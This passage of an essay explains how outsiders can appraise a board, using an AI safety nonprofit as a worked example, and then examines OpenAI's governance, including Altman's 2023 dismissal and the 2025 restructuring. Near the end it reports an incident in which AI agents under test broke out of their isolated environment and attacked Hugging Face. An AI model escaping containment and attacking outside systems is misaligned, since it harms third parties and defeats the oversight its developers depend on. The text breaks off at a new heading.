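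For other workers, chosen at random, the researchers automatically recorded some answers as complaints, whatever the worker had said. Anyone who saw a recorded complaint couldn't tell whether the worker had made it. This increased reports of threats by 45% and raised reports of physical and sexual harassment to nearly four times their original level.

Two gentler methods increased reporting much less. Some interviewers chatted about family and hobbies to build trust, and some left out questions that would identify the worker's team and supervisor. Neither method had a significant effect on its own, although Boudreau and colleagues saw hints that both worked better when combined with the altered answers. A friendly reviewer who promises to keep names out of the report may therefore still hear very little.

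The nonprofit's reviewers could use the same method for a yes-or-no question, such as "Have you kept a serious concern from the board because you feared the consequences?" They would first explain to the 39 staff other than the chief executive that the software will change nine answers, chosen at random, to "yes". If the results show 15 yeses, nine came from the software and the other six came from the 30 unchanged answers, a rate of 20%. That suggests about eight of the 39 have held something back.

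The estimate is rough with so few people, and the reviewers can't follow up on any individual answer. The gain in candour might also be smaller than in Bangladesh, because researchers at an AI nonprofit probably have less to fear from their managers than garment workers do. Still, the board would learn that it may have a problem without any one employee having to report it.

Reviewers must also decide when to act on a complaint from only one person. Boudreau and colleagues estimated that only 8% of teams with at least one victim of sexual harassment had two or more. Reviewers who waited for a second complaint would miss most cases. They can wait for several people to make the same vague complaint, but one credible account of something serious should be enough to start checking the records.

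Anonymity also has a drawback. *The Effect of Anonymity in Upward Performance Evaluations* found that managers changed their behaviour less in response to employees' voluntary criticism when it was anonymous. Making feedback compulsory reduced this problem, perhaps because criticism is harder to dismiss as one person's grievance when everyone had to answer. This is another reason to interview all the staff.

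Reviewers can't promise complete confidentiality. The Chartered Governance Institute UK & Ireland makes exceptions for unlawful practices, demands from regulators or courts, and rare cases in which a reviewer thinks an authority ought to know. Before staff talk to reviewers, they should be told about these exceptions and about any plans to analyse the reviewers' notes with AI, as Independent Audit does. The institute wants the terms to cover how reviewers will bring a whistleblower's report to the chair or board without exposing the person. A report about the chair should go to the outside fund.

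Between reviews, boards can follow Karnofsky's suggestion to appoint one director as a staff liaison, who talks to employees often, offers confidentiality on request and tries to build trust, for instance through regular office hours. He has seen this help to some extent. Outside reviewers who come once every three years have much less time to earn employees' trust.

### Watching a meeting

Observation lets reviewers see things that directors may not think to mention. Independent Audit says its reviewers sit quietly in the room. Reviewers could note how long each item takes, who speaks, and what happens when someone disagrees. They can also look for the FRC's risk factors for poor decisions, such as one dominant person, poor papers, a chair who cuts debate short, and managers who bring matters to the board for sign-off rather than discussion.

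In the example, the reviewers attend a three-hour meeting in September. Staff presentations take two hours, and the board then approves a new two-year research programme in nine minutes. At the end, the chair offers a closed session, in which directors talk without the chief executive or other staff, but nobody asks for one.

Karnofsky warns against asking directors whether they want a closed session, because saying yes implies that they have something negative to say. He advises whoever runs the meeting to schedule closed sessions and make sure they happen. When the reviewers go back to the minutes, they find only two closed sessions in three years.

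Directors may behave better when reviewers observe a board meeting, and the chief executive may have arranged an easy agenda. The reviewers should therefore choose which meeting to observe and ask several people afterwards whether it was typical. Minutes of other meetings also help, though they rarely show who stayed silent.

### Scoring separately and checking the facts

Each reviewer then scores all four goals alone, writes down the evidence for each score, and sends the scores to the outside fund before discussing them with the other reviewer. If they talked first, the more confident reviewer might sway the other, and nobody would know they had disagreed.

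Reviewers should also score the board before reading its self-assessment. In *Effects of Feedback Accountability and Self-Rating Information on Employee Appraisals* (2007), business students played supervisors and rated a fictitious subordinate's clerical work. When the work was poor, students were more lenient if they saw the subordinate's self-rating or expected to give the subordinate feedback. Those who did both gave the highest ratings. Experienced reviewers may be tougher than students, but they will have to face the board eventually. If the fund already holds their scores, it will notice if they later soften them.

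Next, the reviewers send their findings of fact, without scores or interview quotations, to the directors and the chief executive, who have ten working days to reply with corrections. Each correction needs supporting evidence, and scores are not open to negotiation.

In the example, the draft records that reserves fell below six months' costs in March 2025, and both reviewers have given that goal a score of 3. The treasurer then produces a bank statement showing that the reviewers missed a grant that arrived on 31 March, so they raise the score to 4.

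The chair objects to the finding on staff interviews, saying he spoke to two of the direct reports at a Christmas party. He has no notes, and neither of them remembers discussing the chief executive, so the score stays at 1. The final report lists both objections and what the reviewers did about them.

### Working out the result

The reviewers multiply each score by its weight and add up the results. They disagree about the research goal, for which the table uses their average of 2:

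| Goal | Weight | Score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research used by others | 0.40 | 2 | 0.80 |
| Chief executive reviewed | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Conflicts of interest | 0.20 | 4 | 0.80 |
| Reserves | 0.15 | 4 | 0.60 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 2.45 |

The board gets 2.45 out of 4, or 61%.

The chair now argues that the reviewers should drop the research goal, because the board can't make other organisations use its methods. The remaining weights add up to 0.60, so spreading the lost weight proportionally means dividing each of them by 0.60. The chief executive goal then counts for 41.7%, conflicts for 33.3% and reserves for 25%. The new total is (0.25 + 0.80 + 0.60) ÷ 0.60 = 2.75 out of 4, or 69%. This is about seven and a half percentage points higher than before, although the board's work hasn't changed.

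Dropping a goal raises the result whenever the score for that goal is below the overall average, which here is 2.45:

| Goal dropped | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 61% |
| Research used by others | 69% |
| Chief executive reviewed | 73% |
| Conflicts of interest | 52% |
| Reserves | 54% |

The chair has a reasonable point about the research goal, but he should have made it when the board adopted the goal. As with any late change to a goal, the reviewers can print 69% beside the original 61% but not in its place.

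Missing evidence needs a strict rule for the same reason. If the reviewers leave out any goal they can't check, the board can raise its result from 61% to 73% by withholding its reviews of the chief executive. If they score the goal 0 instead, the result falls to 55%, so the board has no reason to withhold the reviews. When evidence is missing for a reason outside the board's control, such as a fire, the report can show the result with and without the goal.

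### Minimum scores for essential duties

An average lets a board make up for neglecting one duty by doing well at others. If the nonprofit's board had never reviewed the chief executive but scored 4 on everything else, it would still get 75%. Most people would call that a good mark, even though the board had neglected what Karnofsky considers its most important job.

The mandate can prevent this by setting a minimum score for essential duties. In the example, the board must score at least 2 on both the chief executive goal and the conflicts goal, whatever its total. It scored 1 on the chief executive goal, so the report records "minimum not met" beside the 61%. Dropping the research goal doesn't change that. The list of essential duties should be short. If every goal had a minimum, almost every board would miss at least one, and readers would start to ignore the warning.

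The total depends heavily on the weights, which are a matter of judgement. If all four goals counted equally, the same scores would give 69%. Someone deciding whether to fund the nonprofit should therefore look at the four separate scores first. The total is mainly useful for comparing the board's result with its previous one under the same goals and weights, and even then a change of two or three points means very little.

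### When reviewers disagree

The nonprofit claimed that four outside organisations used its research. A government institute confirmed that it runs the methods on every model it tests, so both reviewers counted it. A start-up on the list had closed without using them, so neither reviewer counted it. An AI developer had tried the methods once, on one model, and a university group taught them to its students. Reviewer A counted both as use, but Reviewer B counted neither, because they thought an organisation uses a method only if it regularly relies on that method in its own testing.

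They discussed the question and neither changed their mind. The score of 2 in the calculation is an average that neither of them gave, so the report should show what each thought:

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research used by others | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Chief executive reviewed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Conflicts of interest | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Reserves | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Total out of 4 | 2.85 | 2.05 | 2.45 |
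| Result | 71% | 51% | 61% |

A sentence below the table can explain that Reviewers A and B disagree about whether a single trial and a university course count as use. A funder who mainly wants the methods to reach students can then rely on Reviewer A's score, and one who wants developers to test their models regularly can rely on Reviewer B's. The board also learns that it needs to define "use" before the next period starts.

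It is normal for competent reviewers to disagree. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) reports a correlation of 0.68 between supervisors' ratings of people in non-managerial jobs, where 1 would be perfect agreement. It advises against using one figure for all jobs, because agreement depends on the job. Directors' work is harder to observe than most work, so reviewers may well agree less about a board.

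Averaging the reviewers' scores doesn't work for a goal with a minimum score. If one reviewer scored the board 1 on the chief executive goal and the other scored it 3, the board would pass with an average of 2, even though one reviewer thought it had failed. The outside fund should instead ask a third reviewer to examine that goal alone, and the report should include all three scores.

### Signs of a failed review

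A review can follow all seven steps on paper and still be worthless. The easiest sign to spot is that the reviewers didn't interview any staff. In the example, without those interviews, the reviewers might have believed the chair's claim that he had consulted the direct reports, and scored the chief executive goal 3 instead of 1. The board would then have scored 74% overall and met both minimum scores.

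Readers can't easily tell when a board has withheld papers, because the report can leave out whatever the reviewers never saw. The report should therefore list every document the reviewers requested, with the date it arrived or the board's reason for refusing it. If there is no such list, readers should ask for one.

High scores on every goal may mean that the goals were easy or that the reviewers wanted to be liked. A reader can check whether the report gives specific evidence for each score and whether the reviewers found anything the board should have done better. A reader can also compare the final scores with the ones the reviewers sent to the fund before they talked to each other. If the earlier scores were noticeably lower, someone should explain why they rose.

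The last sign is a report that records no dissent. Two reviewers who gave identical scores for everything, with identical reasons, probably didn't score separately. Disagreements among the directors can be left out too. The Chartered Governance Institute UK & Ireland advises reviewers and clients to agree how to handle differences of view that should stay out of the main report. This is tactful, but an outside appraisal should at least describe the disagreement, without names if necessary.

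Suppose one director tells the reviewers that she twice asked the chair to interview staff about the chief executive, and that he refused both times. Neither request is in the minutes. If the reviewers also leave this out of their report, a funder will assume that all seven directors were happy to base the chief executive's review on a lunch.

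## Reporting the findings and acting on them

The AI safety nonprofit in the example now has a report that scores its board at 61%, records "minimum not met", and describes how the chair reviewed the chief executive's performance over lunch. The outside fund that appointed the reviewers could show the report only to the directors, publish a summary, or publish it in full.

People speak more frankly if the report stays private. American nuclear operators keep their inspection grades secret for this reason. In a small organisation, people may reasonably worry about being identified, since "a manager who handles the budget" can only be one person. But when the report is private, outsiders have to rely on what the board chooses to tell them. In 2011 the British charity Oxfam GB investigated staff in Haiti who had paid for sex, and several of them left. Oxfam announced that there had been misconduct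 but didn't say what kind. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, later concluded that Oxfam should have been franker with it at the time. The public learned the details from The Times in February 2018.

Full publication lets anyone check the reviewers' reasoning, but staff would say less in interviews and the board's lawyers would argue over every adjective.

A public summary is usually the best compromise, as long as the reviewers write it. A chair might truthfully write that the review praised the board's management of reserves and conflicts of interest and identified opportunities to strengthen the chief executive's appraisal. The reviewers would say that the board scored 1 out of 4 for appraising the chief executive, below the minimum of 2, because it had interviewed no staff in three years.

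Their summary should also give the original goals, the main evidence for each score, any disagreement between the reviewers, any documents the board withheld, and the board's reply. It should cover whether the board reviewed the chief executive properly, but not what her staff think of her. The fund can keep the full report and show it in confidence to a funder or regulator with a good reason to read it.

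### What companies and charities disclose

Chairs of British listed companies have a lot of control over what the public learns about their boards. The FRC encourages the chair to summarise the review's outcomes and actions in the annual report, so the person who oversaw the review also describes it. The Chartered Governance Institute's *Board evaluation review published today shows there's room for improvement* (2021) reports that a government-requested study found no evidence of widespread market failure in external reviews but did find room for more transparency.

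Each year the FRC reads the annual reports of 100 companies that follow its code. According to its *Value of UK Corporate Governance Code flexibility highlighted in latest reporting review* (2026), 39 of them departed from at least one provision, up from 25 the year before. Board performance reviews were among the most common subjects of these departures. The FRC found good examples of companies reporting the findings of their board reviews, but in general companies too often said what the board had discussed or decided without explaining what changed as a result.

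The law firm Macfarlanes' *Corporate Law Update* (2026) describes this as confusing a decision with its consequences. For example, a company might report that its board decided to recruit a director who understands cyber security, but a shareholder would also want to know whether the new director found anything wrong.

The FRC's *Annual Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2025) contrasts a thin disclosure with a fuller one. Both come from companies explaining why they had not held an external board review, as eight of that year's 100 companies did. The FRC lists five things a strong explanation would typically include, but even its fuller example lacks some of them:

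| What the FRC looks for | Thin disclosure | Fuller disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the last external review | Missing | Missing, though it says one was due in 2021 |
| Reason for not holding one | An anonymous questionnaire was enough | The board's membership had changed too much |
| What the company did instead | An internal questionnaire | Internal reviews for 2022, 2023 and 2024, with an outside firm's survey |
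| Whether it plans an external review | Missing | The board will choose a method during 2025 |
| What the internal review found | Missing | Missing, though it refers readers to further details |

The fuller version is more useful because shareholders can see that the company has put off an external review for years. They can also question the company's reason, since the FRC's guidance suggests that an outsider may be particularly helpful when a board has a new chair. But neither version shows whether the board is doing its job well.

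Directors' lack of time, one of Karnofsky's main complaints about nonprofit boards, also gets little attention. In its 2024 study, the FRC found that fewer than 30% of companies said their annual board review had considered directors' other commitments, and those companies gave very little detail.

Listed companies can report clearly against goals. HSBC had a target of 35% women in senior leadership by 2025, and the FRC quotes HSBC's report that it had reached 34.6% by the end of 2024. Barclays promised to pay at least 85% of its suppliers' invoices, by value, on time, and paid 93% on time in both 2022 and 2023. Readers can see that Barclays kept its promise and that the target was rather easy. The nonprofit could report on its own board just as briefly: "The board promised every year to review the chief executive using staff interviews, but did not do so in any of the three years."

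Charities can disclose even less, since neither the British charity code nor New Zealand's regulator asks them to publish what a review found.

### Who can act on a bad finding

The board can act fastest because it needs nobody's permission to replace its chair or start interviewing staff. It can also abolish its own seats. After criticism of its response to Hurricane Katrina, the American Red Cross commissioned a governance review with outside advisers in 2006. The review recommended shrinking the 50-member board to 20 or fewer, the board agreed, and Congress changed the organisation's charter the next year. However, a Senate committee had been pressing the Red Cross for answers, and local chapters elected most of the board. A board that chooses its own members and faces no outside scrutiny has less reason to cut its own seats.

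Some nonprofits have an appointing body, such as a church, a government or a parent charity, that can refuse to reappoint directors and sometimes remove them. The appointing body may also have motives of its own. In 2016 Kentucky's governor, Matt Bevin, dissolved the University of Louisville's board of trustees, calling it dysfunctional. A judge ruled that he had exceeded his powers, and the university's accreditor put it on probation over political interference. The state legislature then passed a law that let him appoint a new board. An independent finding against the old board might have made his case more convincing, but it would not have given him more legal power.

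Funders usually can't dismiss directors, but they can hold back money. A week after the Times article, Oxfam agreed to stop bidding for new British government funding until ministers were satisfied with its standards. Oxfam couldn't bid again for about three years, and within weeks of being allowed to, it was suspended by the government over new allegations in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Sanctions like these put pressure on directors, but they may also harm people who depend on the charity's programmes. A funder could instead hold back a small part of a grant, say $50,000 out of $500,000, until the board answers the report.

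Regulators and attorneys general have the strongest legal powers. The Charity Commission gave Oxfam an official warning in 2019, required an action plan, and supervised the charity until early 2021. In 2018, New York's attorney general sued the Donald J. Trump Foundation, alleging that it had misused charitable money and that its board hadn't met since 1999. The foundation agreed to dissolve, and a judge later ordered Trump to pay $2 million to other charities. The attorney general sued almost two decades after the last board meeting, and had evidence of much more than missed meetings.

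If an outside appraisal finds that a nonprofit's board reviewed its chief executive only by having lunch with them, an attorney general is unlikely to sue over it. If the directors ignore the finding, the nonprofit's funders are the most likely to make them act.

### Giving a finding force

The mandate can set out what happens after a bad result before anyone knows what the result is. For the nonprofit in the example, it might include some of these measures:

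| Measure | How it would work | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Written response | Within 60 days the board accepts or rejects each finding, with reasons, and names a person and a date for each repair | A few days' work, and the reply may be empty |
| Automatic publication | The fund publishes the summary on day 61, with or without a reply | The board loses control of the timing, even during a crisis |
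| Follow-up review | A year later, one reviewer checks only the goals the board missed | Two or three days' fees, and more interviews for staff |
| Re-election | A chair whose board misses a minimum score can't serve another term unless the other directors publish their reasons for keeping him | Good candidates may refuse to serve |
| Chief executive's pay or renewal | The board considers how far she met her own goals | She has more reason to influence what staff tell the reviewers |

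The first two measures take little effort and work well together. Without a deadline, a board can keep a report "under consideration" indefinitely. Automatic publication removes the benefit of stalling, although the board may send a short, noncommittal reply just to meet the deadline. In a useful reply, the board would state, for example, that by 30 September the vice-chair will interview all six of the chief executive's direct reports and four other employees, and will give the board a written review. The follow-up reviewer can then ask those ten people whether the interviews took place.

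The chief executive shouldn't lose money because the board failed to review her. Her pay should depend only on how well she meets her own goals. Refusing to renew her contract is a much bigger step, and the board would first need to look at the whole of her work, which it has never done.

Tying re-election to the review puts pressure on the right people, but it may also deter those who would do the job well. Many directors are unpaid, and some won't risk public criticism for a volunteer role. Suppose eight people would normally agree to join a board, but three of them would refuse if their review were going to be published. A board that fills one or two seats a year can manage with the other five, but a rural clinic that can find only three qualified people may be left with an empty seat. Some of those who refuse, though, may be people who wanted the prestige and never planned to read the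 board papers.

Directors who fear a bad score may also avoid worthwhile risks. Suppose the nonprofit must choose between two research projects. The safe one has a 90% chance of producing a modest improvement in testing. The ambitious one has a 20% chance of producing something ten times as valuable, so it is worth more than twice as much on average. A board that would lose its chair if the project failed will tend to choose the safe one. Sanctions should therefore depend on whether the board carries out duties it can control, such as reviewing the chief executive, rather than on whether a risky project succeeds.

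### Whether an advisory review is ornamental

A reasonable objection is that outside appraisal doesn't matter if the reviewers can't remove anyone. The directors could thank them for the report, publish a courteous response and change nothing. The Peach Bottom nuclear plant gives this objection some support, since the industry's inspectors complained about the plant but it took a federal order to shut it.

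Other people can act on a finding once they know about it. Donors can give elsewhere, prospective directors can decline to join, and staff can leave or ask awkward questions at the next meeting. Oxfam's experience in Haiti is good evidence for this. Oxfam investigated misconduct there in 2011 and dealt with the staff involved, but its government funding came under threat only in 2018, after a newspaper published the details.

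Still, newspapers will be far more interested in aid workers paying for sex than in a board that scored 1 out of 4 for appraising its chief executive. Most findings about boards are dull, and publishing one on a website may have no effect unless someone with influence over the board reads it. If two funders supply 80% of a nonprofit's income and both have agreed to wait for the board's response before renewing their grants, the directors will probably take the review seriously. The objection is largely right for a foundation funded by a $200 million endowment whose staff are content, because its directors can ignore almost anything short of a lawsuit.

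Giving reviewers the power to dismiss directors would create other problems. Directors would bring lawyers to their interviews and admit as little as possible. The reviewers would also become a kind of second board, and someone else would need the power to remove them.

A narrower power would avoid some of these problems. The organisation's bylaws could let an outside body replace the chair only if the board misses the same minimum score in a full review and again in the follow-up a year later. The chair in the example would then have a year to arrange some staff interviews, and if he didn't, it would be hard to argue that the reviewers had treated him unfairly. The board would have to adopt this rule while it still expected to pass, or a funder would have to make it a condition of a grant.

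## What AI developers' boards have promised and who can replace them

An outsider appraising the board of a frontier AI developer, a company that builds the most capable general AI models, would first need to know what its directors have promised and who could replace them if they broke a promise. OpenAI and Anthropic have made the most elaborate promises. Both are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. At Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, directors answer to the owners, as they do at an ordinary company.

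The position in late 2026 was as follows:

| | Purpose the board must serve | Who appoints and removes directors | Written safety duties | Stock market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity | A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, whose directors choose one another | On safety, directors may consider only the mission, and a Foundation committee can halt releases | Not listed, but aims to list in 2027 |
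| Anthropic | Developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, balanced against other interests | A trust elects and removes the majority, and shareholders, led by the founders, vote on the rest | The duty to balance those interests, and a published safety framework | Listed in November 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | No separate purpose, as part of Alphabet | Alphabet's shareholders, with most votes held by two founders | A published safety framework | Alphabet is listed |
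| Meta | The ordinary duties of a company board | Shareholders, with most votes held by Mark Zuckerberg | A published safety framework | Listed |
| xAI | No separate purpose, as part of SpaceX | SpaceX's shareholders, led by Elon Musk | A published safety framework | SpaceX listed in June 2026 |

A safety framework is a developer's policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches set thresholds. OpenAI uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

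### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory whose board chose its own members. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money and left the nonprofit's board in control. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion by 2024, according to an article in The Conversation, but had no seat on that board.

In November 2023 OpenAI's board had six members. Sam Altman was the chief executive, Greg Brockman the president and Ilya Sutskever the chief scientist. Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner didn't work for the company. On 17 November the board dismissed Altman at a meeting Brockman did not attend. According to *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025), the board announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and removed Brockman as its chairman, and Brockman resigned from the company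 the same day.

Within three days, nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. Microsoft had assured them of jobs. Mira Murati, whom the board had made interim chief executive on the Friday and replaced on the Sunday, also signed. By 22 November Altman was back in charge. D'Angelo kept his seat on a new board with Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Neither Altman nor Brockman got a seat at first.

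The old board had all the legal power it needed, and no shareholder could outvote it. Its decision was reversed without anyone going to court because the board couldn't run a laboratory without its staff, and Microsoft had made it easy for them to leave.

Karnofsky's test of a good director is whether their decisions serve the mission. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the dismissal had done so, because the directors gave one general reason and no examples. Six months later, Toner said in an interview that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. If a written rule had already required the chief executive to tell directors about every major release two weeks ahead, the board could have cited a specific breach and its date.

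That might not have been enough, because many employees expected to sell shares in a deal that reportedly valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and a long fight with the chief executive put the sale at risk. But it would at least have given staff and investors something specific to argue about.

### WilmerHale's review

The new board then had outsiders judge the old board's decision. A committee of two directors, Taylor and Summers, hired the law firm WilmerHale to examine the events that led to the dismissal. The firm interviewed dozens of people, including members of the old board, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings, but not the evidence behind them.

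According to the summary, trust between Altman and the old board had broken down. The directors hadn't acted out of concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They moved quickly and did not warn important stakeholders, hold a full inquiry or give Altman a chance to respond. WilmerHale concluded that the board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI's board expressed full confidence in him and returned him to the board.

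Most people would have wanted to know whether the directors had good reasons to dismiss Altman, given what they knew at the time, and those two conclusions don't answer that. A board may dismiss a chief executive for almost any honest reason and is rarely obliged to, so nearly every dismissal, wise or foolish, is allowed but not required. To judge the directors' reasons, a reviewer would have had to say which of Altman's statements, if any, were misleading and how much they mattered. The criticism of the board's haste was more useful, because a future board could act on it.

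The arrangements for the review were also weak. Taylor and Summers had taken no part in the dismissal, so they weren't judging their own decision. But they owed their seats to the deal that brought Altman back, and a finding that the old board had been right would have been very awkward for them. They chose the reviewer, WilmerHale, and OpenAI published the only account of its findings. WilmerHale also had no goals set before the dismissal against which to judge either Altman or the directors.

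Toner and McCauley, who had lost their seats, gave evidence to the firm. After the summary appeared, they said in a joint statement that they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable". Two months later they complained in The Economist that OpenAI had given few specifics to justify keeping Altman and hadn't shown the report to employees, the press or the public. Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine that they did not accept the pair's account, and that the review had rejected the idea that a safety concern required replacing Altman.

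Readers can't settle this disagreement from the summary. The former directors have their own decision to defend, as the new ones did. A fuller report would have let outsiders check both accounts against the documents.

### The 2025 restructuring

In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised into a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, which does the research and sells the products. The Foundation received about 26% of the company, a stake then worth $130 billion, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). By December 2026 the Foundation had become the country's largest charity, according to a New York Times report relayed in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

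The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gives the Foundation's board the sole power to appoint the company's directors for as long as the Foundation holds its special Class N shares. It also gives the Foundation the power to remove them, but doesn't describe that power as "sole". A scholar of nonprofit accountability argues in The Conversation that the nonprofit board has in effect given up nearly three-quarters of its control. That is true of its claim on the money, but the Class N shares matter more for votes on directors.

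The attorneys general of California and Delaware had leverage because OpenAI held charitable assets in California and was incorporated in Delaware. They normally leave nonprofit boards alone, but both negotiated conditions before agreeing not to object. California's memorandum ends only if both sides consent, and a San Francisco court would hear any dispute about it. Delaware set out its conditions in a separate Statement of No Objection. According to Mondaq's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments*, they include putting public safety ahead of shareholders' interests and keeping the nonprofit's access to OpenAI's research.

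The obvious gap is that the Foundation's directors were mostly appointing themselves to the company's board. When the restructuring took effect, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, also sat on that board. If one of them performed badly at the company, the people with the power to remove him were his colleagues there. Nobody outside the Foundation can vote its directors out. Route Fifty reports that OpenAI did not respond when the news site CalMatters asked how it would keep the Foundation independent.

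The overlap continued in July 2026, when David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY joined both the Foundation's board and the company's (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the restructuring, points out that both men run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

### Clauses that could serve as goals

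The memorandum is the closest thing any large AI developer has to a set of goals for its board, because OpenAI agreed to its terms in writing before the period for which an outsider might judge it. In the quotations below, "NFP" means the nonprofit and "PBC" means the company.

| Paragraph | Promise | What a reviewer could check |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | On safety and security, the company's directors must "consider only the Mission" | Papers and minutes for each safety decision, including any mention of revenue or rivals |
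| 10 | The safety committee's chair has "full observation rights to attend all PBC Board and committee meetings" | Attendance records and the dates on which papers arrived |
| 11 | The committee can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems" | Each release the committee examined, what it asked for and what the company did |
| 13 | The company gives the nonprofit "reasonable services and resources without compensation" | The nonprofit's requests and the company's answers |
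| 14 | Within a year, "at least one current NFP director" besides the committee's chair sits only on the nonprofit's board | The two lists of directors in late October 2026 |
| 17 | The company issues "fully public reports at least annually that demonstrate its progress toward its mission" | The report's date and the evidence in it |
| 21 | Directors who sit on both boards take yearly training in their duties to each | Attendance records |

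Paragraph 14 comes closest to a proper goal because it has a number and a deadline, but its wording could be disputed. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to its board and made him a non-voting observer on the company's board. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) calls for at least two directors, including the committee's chair, who don't serve on the company's board, and Kolter and Christiano meet that number. California's paragraph calls for a "current" director. Christiano counts if that means current at the deadline, but not if it means already on the board when OpenAI signed. The first reading is more natural, but the point could easily have been settled in 2025.

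Paragraph 17 is weaker than it looks. It requires a public report every year, whereas Delaware law requires only a statement to stockholders every two years. But the company writes the report, chooses the evidence and has to demonstrate "progress", so it could describe a year of cheaper products and new grants and leave out everything that went wrong. OpenAI had published no such report when Not For Private Gain checked in September 2026, with the first year almost over. The campaign wants the report to include how often the safety committee used its powers, what staff and money it had, and when it learned of each serious incident, all of which an outsider could compare from year to year.

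Paragraph 8 matters most and is the hardest to check, because directors seldom write down that they approved a launch because a rival was about to overtake them. A reviewer would have to look for indirect signs, such as a paper on a model's dangers that also describes what the developer would lose by delaying, or tests that end on the day of a planned announcement.

The memorandum lets California hire experts at OpenAI's expense, but only to examine certain major transactions, such as a change of control or a change to the company's mission. It does not provide for experts to judge how the directors handle safety. The attorney general's staff can ask about safety when they meet the company's senior people each quarter and members of the nonprofit's board twice a year.

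The Not For Private Gain campaign has checked each promise against public information. Of the promises in the memorandum's first 18 paragraphs, it rated five as compliant, six as "presumed compliant" and three as potentially noncompliant, including the mission-only rule. It called the other four partly met, uncertain or not yet due. The five compliant ratings are fairly convincing because they come from critics with good reason to find fault. The six "presumed compliant" ratings mostly show how little outsiders can see. In its earlier *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), the campaign called the final terms a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first plan, though still contrary to its charitable mission.

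### The Safety and Security Committee

The committee in paragraphs 10 and 11 predates the restructuring. OpenAI formed it in May 2024 with four directors, including Altman, so the chief executive was helping to oversee his own safety decisions (OpenAI, 2024). Kolter joined that summer, and in September Altman left and Kolter became chair. Since the restructuring, the committee has belonged to the nonprofit, and a contract between the nonprofit and the company gives it what the memorandum calls "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety. OpenAI hasn't published the contract.

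The committee can stop a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Kolter testified in 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman, that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. He said it had also caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back. This is good evidence that the committee can delay releases in practice, but it's harder to say whether two formal requests is a lot. A reviewer would want to know how many releases the committee had examined, what worried it about those two, and whether the company had changed anything before the committee approved them.

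The memorandum entitles the committee's chair to whatever the company's board receives about safety, but this doesn't cover anything the staff haven't told that board.

That gap may have mattered in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but advised that the tests didn't have to stop. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. Staff patched it and resumed the tests three days later. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were behind the attack, and only after Hugging Face had disclosed it.

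The campaign cites the attack as a reason to doubt that OpenAI was following the mission-only rule. The attack alone is weak evidence, since it could also have happened under directors who never considered money. The ignored warnings are better evidence of carelessness, but they concern decisions by staff. OpenAI hasn't said whether the committee heard about the warnings in June, so what the directors did is unknown.

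If the committee knew and let the tests continue, its reasons should be in the minutes. If nobody told it, the directors hadn't set up a reliable way of hearing bad news, which is the failing that Blue Bell's shareholder alleged over the contaminated ice cream. The agents were running in an internal test, so a veto on releases wouldn't have prevented this attack. The committee would have needed to use its wider authority over how OpenAI develops models.

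It may also lack staff. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help it oversee the company. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reports that the Foundation was looking for an executive director to run its grantmaking. Asked at the trial about safety research, Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the nonprofit "a grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part that "ensures safety". Under paragraph 13, the nonprofit's board decides what resources the nonprofit needs if the two bodies can't agree, so it would be partly responsible for a shortage of staff.

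Christiano, who worked at OpenAI until 2021 and was later one of Anthropic's first trustees, joined the committee in September. Sizov (2026), in the Ukrainian outlet InternetUA, reports him as saying that neither OpenAI nor the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Having said this publicly, he will find it harder to approve a release while keeping quiet about his doubts, though he has only one vote.

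OpenAI's safety framework says that the company will review the document at least once a year and update it before any model reaches the "critical" level of danger. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI last updated it in April 2025, and by September 2026 had declared that a model called Astra had critical hacking abilities without updating it again. OpenAI may have kept the yearly promise, since it could have reviewed the document and decided not to change it. The promise to update it before a model became critical was specific enough to check, and on this account OpenAI did not keep it, though it had announced in August that an update was coming.

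### The change in the mission

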